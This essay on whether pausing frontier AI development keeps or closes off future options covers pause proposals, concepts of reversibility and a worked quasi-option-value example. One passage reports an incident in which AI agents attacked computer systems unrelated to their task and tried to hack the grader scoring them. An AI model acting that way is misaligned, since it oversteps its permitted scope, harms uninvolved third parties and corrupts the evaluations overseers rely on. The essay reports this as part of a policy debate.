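# Whether Pausing Frontier AI Development Preserves Options or Forecloses Them

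## What a pause on frontier AI would stop, and who has proposed one

A pause on frontier AI would halt the training or improvement of AI models beyond a stated level, either for a set time or until some condition is met. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, whether its developer sells it or keeps it in-house. Campaigners and researchers have called for a pause since 2023, mainly because they fear that AI systems will become too capable for humans to control before anyone knows how to make them safe. In 2026 the leading companies began discussing the idea too, usually as a slowdown rather than a halt. By December the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported a worldwide pause if China took part.

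### How developers build and improve a model

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers train a model by running it on enormous amounts of data and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. The first stage, pre-training, uses a broad mass of text and other material. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Running a trained model is called inference, whether the model is answering a customer or writing code for the company that made it.

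Training and inference both need compute, which means either the chips, data centres and electricity or the number of operations these perform. Models also improve through algorithmic progress, which is the development of methods that give the same capability with less compute. Recent advances came from compute, algorithms and larger, better datasets, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. A rule that limits only chips therefore leaves people free to improve the methods.

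Capability also spreads between developers. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gaining much of its ability without repeating the work. Some developers publish their models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, and nobody can recall. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

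Alignment research is the search for ways to make a model do what its developers and users intend, and to check that it does. Some of this work requires studying the most capable models and using a lot of compute, so a carelessly designed pause could stop it too.

The debate over a pause revived in 2026 because of recursive self-improvement, which means AI that builds better AI. In its full form, an AI system designs and trains its own successor without people. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. People still chose the research directions, and the company did not claim to have reached full self-improvement. But a pause would now have to address models that do research as well as large training runs.

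### What stops, who stops and what ends it

The oldest proposals would stop the training of new frontier models. Such a rule might forbid any training run above a certain size, or any run meant to produce a model stronger than a named one. Researchers could still test ideas on small models, with the help of the large models they already have.

Other proposals restrict that help. Under a waiting period, a developer must wait a set number of days before using a newly trained model to help develop its successors. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and also adopted a 14-day waiting period, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated the effects of both measures using its model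 of AI progress, and Lifland (2026) reported the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The six-week delay set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continued. The 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout the period of AI-driven acceleration, delayed the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are one group's modelled medians, and a single delay is not strictly comparable with a standing rule. Even so, the length of a pause is a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows which activity it stops.

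A halt to releases is weaker still. It keeps a model from customers, as when Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). It does not by itself prevent the developer from using the model internally or training the next one, so it does not count as a pause under the definition used here.

Governments could also limit chip production, but this would work slowly because the chips already in data centres would keep running. Switching those chips off would be faster but much more expensive. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, warns that if the United States and China had to pause together without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time.

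Who stops matters at least as much. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic argued that this "accomplishes much less" because it changes who the front-runner is and leaves everyone else where they were. A national pause covers all the developers under one government. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose one with almost no preparation, but that it would give at most a year or so before Chinese developers caught up. The group says an international pause could give years and potentially decades. That would require at least one more government to agree, and each government would have to verify that the others had stopped, a problem that has its own literature.

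A pause can end on a set date, when a condition is met, or by a vote. A date is the simplest option and anyone can check it, but it arrives whether or not the danger has passed. A condition, such as proof that developers can control the next generation of models, fits the purpose better, but people can disagree about whether it has been met, and it may never be. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett similarly tied the start of a pause to a test. Under their proposal, a developer whose model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities halts certain work, and other developers halt too once they hear of it. A vote by a legislature or the parties to a treaty would make ending the pause a political decision. Anthropic therefore wants any credible pause to specify in advance what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

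### Pausing and slowing down

A slowdown, which its supporters in the industry usually call pacing, limits how fast capabilities advance without halting them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm that they do, not that training or technical progress halts.

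A pause and a slowdown can be stricter and looser versions of the same rule. The AI Futures Project suggested four measures for the United States, and the first is a true pause. Companies would have to devote all their compute to serving outside customers and leave idle any chips they could not use that way. (The group noted two ways companies could still make progress. They might generate training data beforehand and store it, and their engineers would go on making inference cheaper.) The second measure loosens the requirement, which turns the pause into a slowdown. At least 70% of compute goes to customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results the company must publish, which leaves about 5% for making models more capable. The publication requirement is meant to spare auditors from having to distinguish safety work from capability work, since a company that used the safety share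 to get ahead would be handing its discoveries to competitors.

The third measure would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training nine months earlier. The fourth would limit the risk each company could pose, with outside assessors judging whether it stayed under the limit. The authors gave 1% existential risk per company per month as an example. The group has since become less keen on the fourth measure, and Lifland now prefers caps on research compute to rules that depend on such judgements.

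People disagree about whether a slowdown is a cautious version of a pause or a substitute for one. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 does not help much if nobody knows where the edge is, so the driver ought to stop. After reading Amodei's second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. The comparison works only if the driver learns nothing about the road by moving. Amodei holds that today's models are the best source of knowledge about what goes wrong, and on that view, continuing slowly would reveal some of the dangers ahead.

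### The proposals from 2023 to December 2026

The first pause proposal to reach a wide public was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. They wanted developers to use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and governments were to impose a moratorium if that could not happen quickly.

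The laboratories did not stop, and Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) concedes that nobody heeded the letter. Amodei thinks the laboratories were right not to stop, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and researchers would have had little to study during a pause. But he now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger.

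Later proposals dropped the fixed term. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, which doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty with a similar aim, which others in the debate call Plan S. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs, but it holds that a race to superintelligence would be worse.

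In June 2026, Anthropic's institute wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up. It did not propose an immediate pause, but said the company expected to take part in one if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also warned that a slowdown that merely let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Some critics rejected the premise. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cited the group's own research against the claim that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

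In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The programmer Simon Willison listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the text. The signatories asked for the means to slow development but left open when anyone should use them, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter is not a call to stop. They went to the government because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that everyone may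 be safer if all slow down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks losing.

The same month, AI Futures Project published a far more detailed plan, *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario, which it calls "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a forecast. The plan centres on a joint regulatory regime with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that, in the scenario, Washington concludes it cannot control events while the race continues, and its analysts insist that China would press on if America slowed alone. Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause of frontier research, but AI Futures Project classes it as an international slowdown, which seems the better label for a decade of managed progress.

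Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. According to AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported the proposal.

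In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if he changed his mind on the last point. But he also asked Congress for a law to slow the industry, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next. On the same day, according to an Axios story that Ya Libnan republished as *AI leaders beg* (2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold.

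The AI Futures Project replied the next day that this was not enough. Lifland wrote that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to reach an international deal. He wrote that the United States should resume only if China proved determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

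Within a week Amodei had moved some way in that direction. AFP's *Anthropic boss backs global AI pause if China included* (2026) reported the change on 7 December, and International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quoted him as saying the chances were "very low" but "we should try". This departs from the November essay less than it seems to, because a pause that binds China removes the first of his three objections, though not the other two, and "very low" is not far from "infeasible". It also returns him to roughly what his company's institute had offered in June.

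Supporters of a pause say that governments can lift it if it turns out to be a mistake, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Critics answer that lifting it would not undo the pause's effects. By then, chips and untested methods would have accumulated, less careful developers would have gained ground, and teams would have broken up. The inspectors might also stay on after their work was done.

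## What it means for an action to be reversible

Strictly speaking, nobody can reverse anything they do, because time runs in one direction. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) gives three examples. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. If an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, people go without that oil for five years, even if the company later pumps every barrel. A couple who divorce will still have been married.

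Neither pausing nor continuing frontier AI development is fully reversible, because lost time cannot be recovered. If developers stopped training frontier models for the first half of 2027, six months of research would be lost, and some patients might die waiting for a treatment that came six months late. If developers continued, anyone who had wanted to use those months to prepare while models were weaker could not get them back.

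Read strictly, a rule against irreversible acts forbids both pausing and continuing, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Every available step, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them. The strict sense is still a useful reminder that waiting always involves some loss. But how bad a delay is depends on what people lose by it, and calling the loss irreversible does not help us judge that.

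Whether an action is reversible also depends on how one describes it. Sunstein notes that a government can tear up a highway but cannot go back and use the land for something else in the month when it built the road. Supporters who call a pause reversible usually mean the prohibition, which a legislature could repeal in a day. Critics who disagree mean the chips, rivals and scattered teams that the prohibition leaves behind. They can both be right. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, separates the two by setting two conditions for a reversible technology: people must be able to stop developing and deploying it, and they must be able to undo its undesirable results, whether material, institutional or symbolic. If we apply these conditions to a pause, repealing it meets only the first.

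Psychiatry has a similar problem with deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in a patient's brain. One argument in its favour was that surgeons can remove the device. According to BMJ's *Reversibility, Colds, and Neurosurgery* (2019), critics now challenge this because researchers are learning that some of the effects are permanent.

### Restoring the state, the choices or the value

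People who rely on the word "reversible" seldom define it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) read 996 scientific articles in full for *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* and found 91 that made substantive use of either concept. About three-quarters of the 91 gave no definition.

In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), the philosopher Neil Manson distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term. He asks what each sense applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The thermodynamic sense is close to the strict one, since no real physical process is completely reversible. Doctors call an injury irreversible when no treatment will restore the lost function, which assumes that the patient was better off before. In economics, an act is irreversible to the extent that the money spent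 on it cannot be recovered. If a firm buys a car for $30,000 and could resell it for $24,000, then $6,000 of the purchase is irreversible. A bank deposit can be withdrawn, but none of the money spent on advertising can be recovered.

For a pause it helps to ask what would have to come back, and there are at least three candidates.

The most demanding standard of reversibility requires restoring the earlier physical state. The same trees would have to stand in the same forest, or the same engineers would have to sit in front of the same machines. This standard is easy to understand but often stricter than anyone needs. For example, a developer that sold its chips during a pause and later bought better ones would not care that it hadn't restored the earlier state.

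A weaker requirement is that the people who took an action can later do what they could have done before. This sense of reversibility matters most for a pause, because supporters of a pause argue that it keeps a decision open. But a choice can be formally available and still be unavailable in practice. Sunstein discusses an American court case about environmental impact statements, in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, observed that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than to drop one they have just begun, even though they remain free to stop. The same reluctance could work against either side in the AI debate. A company with a half-built data centre will be reluctant to pause, and a government that has spent years building an inspectorate will be reluctant to close it.

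The third possibility is to restore the earlier level of value with a substitute. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) takes roughly this approach, defining reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's performance. A substitute is enough when people care only about the function, as with most equipment, but it may not be when they also care about the particular thing. Sunstein argues that some losses are different in kind because people regard what they lost as unique, though he doesn't think this makes such things infinitely valuable, since people trade them off against other goods all the time. An artificial watercourse might carry as much water as a wild river, but those who loved the river would still not accept it as a replacement. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a pause and still disagree about whether anyone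 could make up for its effects.

### Reversal time, reversal cost and what stays changed

Reversal time is how long it takes after a pause ends to regain the choices that existed before it. Reversal cost is what someone must spend or give up to regain them. Reversal time corresponds loosely to the duration of an action's impacts, and reversal cost to the cost of revoking the action, which are two of the three variables Verbruggen uses to measure degrees of reversibility. The third is substitutability. He also notes that the cost of revoking an action depends on time.

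Reversing a pause costs more when it is done in a hurry. Let K(t) be the least a developer would have to pay to regain its earlier choices within time t after the pause ends. K(t) never rises as t grows, since anything achievable in three months is also achievable in six. A developer with budget B has a reversal time equal to the shortest t for which K(t) is no more than B. Suppose a laboratory could rebuild its training programme in two months for $500 million, by outbidding everyone for staff, or in eight months for $100 million. With a budget of $100 million, its reversal time is eight months, while a competitor in the same position with $500 million could recover in two. With $50 million, the laboratory might never recover. A claim that an action is reversible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who could reverse it, by when and at what cost.

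Whether an action counts as reversible depends heavily on the deadline for recovery. Buhr and colleagues compare two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel's fifth assessment report called a change irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change itself had taken. The sixth calls it irreversible if recovery would take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". Suppose a government could impose a pause in a week and developers needed three months to recover from it. By analogy with the older definition, the pause would be irreversible, which seems absurd. Under the newer one, it depends on why anyone cares about the three months. They may not matter if every country has stopped, but they could matter very much if a rival is two months behind.

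Recovery may also need more than removing the cause. The climate scientist Tim Lenton, whom Buhr and colleagues quote, calls a change reversible if the system recovers once the pressure on it falls back below the tipping point, and irreversible if recovery takes a larger push in the other direction. Idling chips is reversible by this definition if their owner maintains them, because the owner can start using them again when the ban ends. Breaking up a research group is irreversible once its members have found other jobs, because lifting the ban will not bring them back unless someone also makes them a good offer.

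When an action is reversed, the earlier choices become available again, but time has passed and other things may have changed too. A company that pauses for a year and then trains the model it had planned has regained its earlier choice, but it may be a year behind where it would otherwise have been. Critics of a pause often compare the world after the pause with the world as it would have been without one, while supporters tend to compare it with the world before the pause. The definition of reversal time used here takes the earlier world as its baseline, so the delay has to be counted separately as a drawback of pausing.

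A pause can be too easy to reverse. Sunstein points out that people sometimes choose to give up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. If any party to an international pause could resume training within a day, the others would have little reason to trust the agreement. The parties might want to make the pause harder to reverse, for example by taking chips out of data centres and storing them where inspectors could watch. That would make the agreement more credible, but it would also make it harder to end the pause if it turned out to be a mistake.

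### Five cases

The three senses often give different answers about the same event.

| Case | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Can anyone restore the earlier choices? | Would a substitute do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct species | No | No | Perhaps for its role in an ecosystem |
| Felled and replanted forest | Partly, over decades or centuries | Yes for logging, much later for visiting old trees | Yes for timber, less so for wildlife |
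| Published model weights | No | The developer cannot make the model private again | Perhaps, if defences against misuse improve |
| Lost technological lead | Not by the former leader's efforts alone | It can build the same model, but not be first | Perhaps, if an agreement gives the same security |
| Dispersed research team | Yes, if enough members agree to return | Yes, after rehiring or training | Usually, once the new team has learned the work |

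Extinction is the clearest example of what Buhr and colleagues call categorical irreversibility, meaning that no reversal is possible on any time scale. Felling a forest is usually irreversible only relative to some time scale. Sunstein says that people can restore even lost forests, though sometimes at a prohibitive cost. But he also quotes a description of Korup, a 60-million-year-old rainforest in Cameroon, as a unique asset whose destruction would be final. A timber company that replants a pine plantation may regain everything it cares about in a few decades, but replanting Korup after logging would not bring back what had grown there.

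Publishing a model's weights takes only an upload, but the developer cannot find every copy afterwards. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, mentions losses for which a remedy might exist but outsiders could never know whether it was enough. Even if everyone who had downloaded the weights promised to delete them, nobody could confirm that they had. Publication therefore removes the option of keeping the weights private, while a developer that keeps them private can still publish them next year. It doesn't follow that the developer should keep them private, since people who could have used the model in the meantime lose that use for good.

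A developer's lead depends on its rivals' progress as well as its own, so a developer that pauses can lose its lead even if it keeps all its chips, staff and models and resumes work the day after the pause ends. Resuming does not undo the progress its rivals made during the pause. The lead survives only if the length of the pause plus the reversal time is shorter than the catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If followers needed twelve months, a leader that paused for six months and had a reversal time of two months would still be ahead, though by less than before. With a reversal time of eight months, it would fall behind before it started advancing again.

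A pause can become harder to reverse the longer it lasts, as the example of the dispersed team shows. A month after a laboratory closes, its former manager can probably call everyone and rehire most of them. Some years later, they have other careers and may have lost some of their skills. From then on, the realistic remedy is to build a new team, and the difficulty of reversal depends on how long its members need to learn the work.

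### Whether a pause is the large change or the small one

Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, has questioned whether irreversibility belongs in the argument. He was answering someone who had argued for delay because AI will probably change the world irreversibly and people are still learning about it. That person thought a 2% better chance of an excellent future was worth far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Barnett replied that all actions are irreversible in a sense, and that large changes merely tend to be less reversible than small ones. The argument therefore seemed to him to amount to a general rule that people should delay large changes to preserve their options. He doubted that delaying the industrial revolution would have been good, and thought that following such a rule in the past would have held up a great deal of material and moral progress.

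Reversibility comes in degrees, as Sunstein and Verbruggen both say, but the size of a change is a poor measure of how reversible it is. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein notes, and hardly matters. A government could move billions of dollars into bonds and sell them again next week. Publishing model weights takes one employee a few minutes but is hard to undo. It is better to estimate the time and cost of reversing a change than to guess them from its apparent size.

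It is also unclear whether pausing or continuing is the larger change. A pause looks small in physical terms, since the chips, the models and most of the people stay where they are. Continuing is the smaller departure from current policy, because governments need do nothing, while an international pause would require new treaties and inspectors inside data centres. But continuing would probably change the world far more over five years, at least if AI goes on improving as quickly as it did in 2026.

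The answer also depends on how long the pause lasts and how many companies it covers. A six-week pause by one company is a small change on almost any measure, and the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would hardly affect when dangerous capabilities arrive. A twenty-year worldwide pause would be one of the largest peacetime interventions in any industry. Barnett's rule of thumb would favour the six-week pause over racing ahead, but it would not favour a long global pause in the same way. Supporters of a long pause therefore have to show that its particular effects are reversible, rather than assume that stopping is a smaller step than continuing.

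The person Barnett was answering replied that people in the eighteenth century could not have used whatever they learned from delaying the industrial revolution, but that delay might have been right if they could have. They added that knowing the revolution turned out well does not show that caution would have been unreasonable at the time. The dispute then becomes whether a pause would teach anyone anything, which affects its option value (the worth of being able to decide later with better information).

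### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even a careful estimate of reversal time and cost covers only effects that someone has thought of. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines the worry that these are a small part of what any action causes. Suppose she helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of their journeys home, and of the journeys of anyone they hold up. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly means a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of her helping the old lady.

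Greaves argues that such effects don't fade over time, since the number of people whose existence depends on the act increases with each generation. The good and bad effects may not cancel out either. If each effect is a step of equal size, up or down at random, the typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps, and averages about 80 after 10,000 steps. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady had better actual consequences than walking on.

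Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless for someone deciding what to do, because it is symmetrical. Suppose there are two possible distant futures, E₁ and E₂, with values V(E₁) and V(E₂). Helping might lead to E₁ and walking on to E₂, or it might be the other way round, and there is no reason to think one pattern likelier than the other. If each has probability p, they contribute this much to the difference in expected value between the two acts:

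p[V(E₁) − V(E₂)] + p[V(E₂) − V(E₁)] = 0

The choice depends on the foreseeable effects, and the unforeseeable ones can be ignored. Pausing and continuing would both certainly change who is born, so on this reasoning neither side can use that as an argument.

She is more troubled by what she calls complex cluelessness, in which there are reasons to expect one act to have substantially better long-run effects than another, reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes malaria bednets. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so one cannot assign them equal weight and let them cancel.

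Pausing and continuing both look much more like Greaves's complex cases, such as donating bednets, than her simple ones, such as helping an old lady across the road. A pause might give safety research time to catch up and get governments used to cooperating. It might also leave less careful developers in the lead, or create a system of surveillance that outlasts the danger. Each of these effects could shape the world for a very long time, and there is no agreed method for adding them up. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she believes.

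Greaves suggests describing such a state of mind with a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Pausing is better on some estimates in the set, and continuing is better on others. A liberal decision rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so it allows both pausing and continuing. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so it allows neither. Calling a pause reversible does not solve this problem, because it does not show that the pause's total effects would be good, or even small.

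People can gather evidence for or against a narrower claim about foreseeable effects, such as "American developers could resume training at the previous scale within four months of a one-year pause, for less than $5 billion." For example, a company could idle one of its clusters for a few weeks and time the restart. If the claim is true, a government that discovers after a year that the pause was a mistake can still act on that, whatever other effects the pause has had.

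The same question applies to continuing, because, as Sunstein says of environmental policy, there may be irreversible losses on every side. If developers continue for a year and nothing goes badly wrong, governments can still pause afterwards, though they would then face more capable models and probably more chips. If the year ends with a catastrophe or with dangerous weights publicly available, governments cannot recover the choices they had before. The comparison should therefore include the probability of each outcome and who will be choosing, as well as reversal times. After a long pause, the option of building a frontier model might be fully intact but belong to a different company or country.

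## The argument that a pause keeps options open

The argument that a pause keeps options open has four premises:

1. Continuing frontier development may cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. Whoever imposes a pause can lift it and have roughly the same choices as before.
3. During the pause, people will learn something that could change what they decide.
4. The delay costs less than that information is worth.

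Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of going well can still accept the argument, which is much of its appeal. But the argument needs all four premises. If people could undo any harm, developers could continue and reverse course when something went wrong. If nobody learned anything during a pause, people would face the same decision afterwards, knowing no more than before, and would have lost the time.

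### Harm that nobody could undo

The worst possible outcomes are human extinction and a permanent loss of control over AI systems, because nobody could correct the mistake after either. Smaller changes may also be hard to reverse. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which schools might be unable to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning. Knowledge is also hard to undo, since a developer can delete a dangerous model but its engineers will still know how they built it.

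Some recent failures would be alarming in a stronger system. Amodei describes the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

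People could probably recover even from that disaster. The claim that AI could cause permanent harm rests on extrapolation to more capable systems, and estimates of the probability vary enormously. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey of AI experts whose median estimate of existential risk was about 10%. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, quotes a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which the chance of losing control is 75% if development runs at full speed.

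### What a later decision is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, identified a flaw in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam, but does not know how much people will come to value the valley. It cannot restore the valley after building the dam, but if it waits, it can still build next year. An analyst who only compares building now with never building overlooks the chance that the government will know more next year and can choose accordingly. That chance can make waiting the better choice even when building now has a positive expected value.

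Economists call the value of learning more before making an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it arises only when a decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the result with two periods, and a simplified version is enough here. Let B be the net benefit of going ahead. Nobody knows B in the first period, but people who wait may discover it before the second. Never going ahead is worth 0, and waiting costs c. Writing E for the average over everything B might turn out to be, the expected values are:

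- Go ahead now: E[B]
- Wait without learning: max(E[B], 0) − c
- Wait and learn: E[max(B, 0)] − c

People who learn nothing must choose one action for all cases. People who learn can choose the better action in each case, and the quasi-option value (QOV) is the difference this makes:

QOV = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

The QOV is never negative, because people can ignore what they learn. Waiting is the best choice exactly when QOV is greater than c. This makes precise the premise that the information is worth more than what is lost by waiting. Information adds to the QOV only if it could change the decision, so the QOV of a pause is zero if people would go ahead whatever they discovered.

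Traeger shows that quasi-option value differs from a related concept in investment theory, often called real option value. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. Real option value is the total value of waiting minus the value of acting now. A pause can therefore have a large quasi-option value and still be worse than continuing development.

The 1974 result is simplest for an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to build a dam. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions need changing when development can proceed by degrees, as AI development can. The result therefore supports a full halt more directly than any particular slowdown. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but it fails when people are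 very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

### When the policy is irreversible too

Irreversibility does not always favour caution. The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out in 2000 that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, which work in opposite directions. If a government makes power stations install scrubbers and the pollution later proves harmless, nobody gets the money back. This is a reason to delay the policy. But pollution can damage an ecosystem permanently, which is a reason to adopt it early.

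A pause can also close off options. If a country that pauses might permanently lose its lead, continuing for now has some option value, since the country could still pause next year. A pause may also discourage investment after it ends, if companies expect another one. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% because a legal change might have extended product liability to them.

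According to the economist Charles Sims, sunk costs and political inflexibility often create more irreversibility than environmental damage does. This is a warning for supporters of a pause, though perhaps a limited one, because Sims was revisiting the result for problems with a tipping point that triggers irreversible damage. A loss of control over AI would be much more like a tipping point than like ordinary pollution.

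How reversible a pause is depends partly on how governments write it. An expiry date makes a pause less likely to continue through inertia, but it does not restore a lead lost during the pause.

### A worked example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that going ahead with a more powerful generation of AI is worth +20 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. The expected value is 18 − 10 = 8, so an analyst whose only options were to go ahead now or never would go ahead now.

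Now suppose that a pause costs 3 and fully reveals whether the technology is dangerous. It is safe with probability 0.9, in which case developers go ahead and collect 20. Otherwise they stop and get 0. The pause is then worth 18 − 3 = 15, compared with 8 for going ahead at once. The quasi-option value is 18 − 8 = 10, so pausing is better at any cost below 10.

Most of the debate is about whether a real pause would be as good as this one. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed.

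| Assumption that changes | Value of pausing | Pausing beats going ahead if |
|---|---|---|
| The pause reveals the danger only with probability q, and otherwise developers go ahead uninformed | 5 + 10q | q is above 0.3 |
| Nobody ever restarts, with probability n | 15 − 18n | n is below 0.39 |
| A rival goes ahead during the pause with probability r, and has a 0.2 risk of disaster | 15 − 22r | r is below 0.32 |

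In the last row, a rival's success is assumed to be worth 20, the same as one's own. If it were worth nothing, r would have to be below about 0.18.

Learning is rarely all or nothing, so the value of a pause also depends on how accurate a test of the technology it produces. Suppose the test gives the right answer with probability a, whether the technology is safe or dangerous, and developers obey it. The pause is then worth 28a − 13, which beats going ahead only if the test is right more than 75% of the time. A test that is right 70% of the time would block so many safe projects that the pause would be worth less than going ahead.

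The example is much less sensitive to the probability of disaster. With full learning at a cost of 3, pausing beats going ahead whenever that probability is above 3%. On these numbers, someone who puts it at 5% and someone who puts it at 15% should both pause, and both should care more about whether they would learn anything from the pause than about the exact probability.

Each threshold assumes that everything else goes perfectly, so checking each probability only against its own threshold can be misleading. Suppose the chance of learning is 0.6, the chance of never restarting is 0.15 and the chance that a rival goes ahead is 0.1. None of these is close to its threshold, but together they reduce the value of pausing to about 7.1 (treating the last two as mutually exclusive), which is less than the 8 from going ahead.

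Different pauses also do badly on different rows. If a single company pauses, its rivals will almost certainly continue, so on these numbers the pause makes sense only if it ends before they catch up. An international pause lowers the chance that a rival goes ahead but may raise the chance that nobody restarts. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes how this could happen unintentionally. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, they may put off the launch each time the date arrives. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries about it more when a single dominant actor or an international body controls the timing.

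### Whether a pause would teach anyone anything

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of learning about a technology. People learn by doing when they develop or deploy it on a larger scale. They learn by waiting when they keep it at its present scale and observe what emerges over time, such as a side effect that takes years to appear. A pause gives up the first kind of learning to get more of the second.

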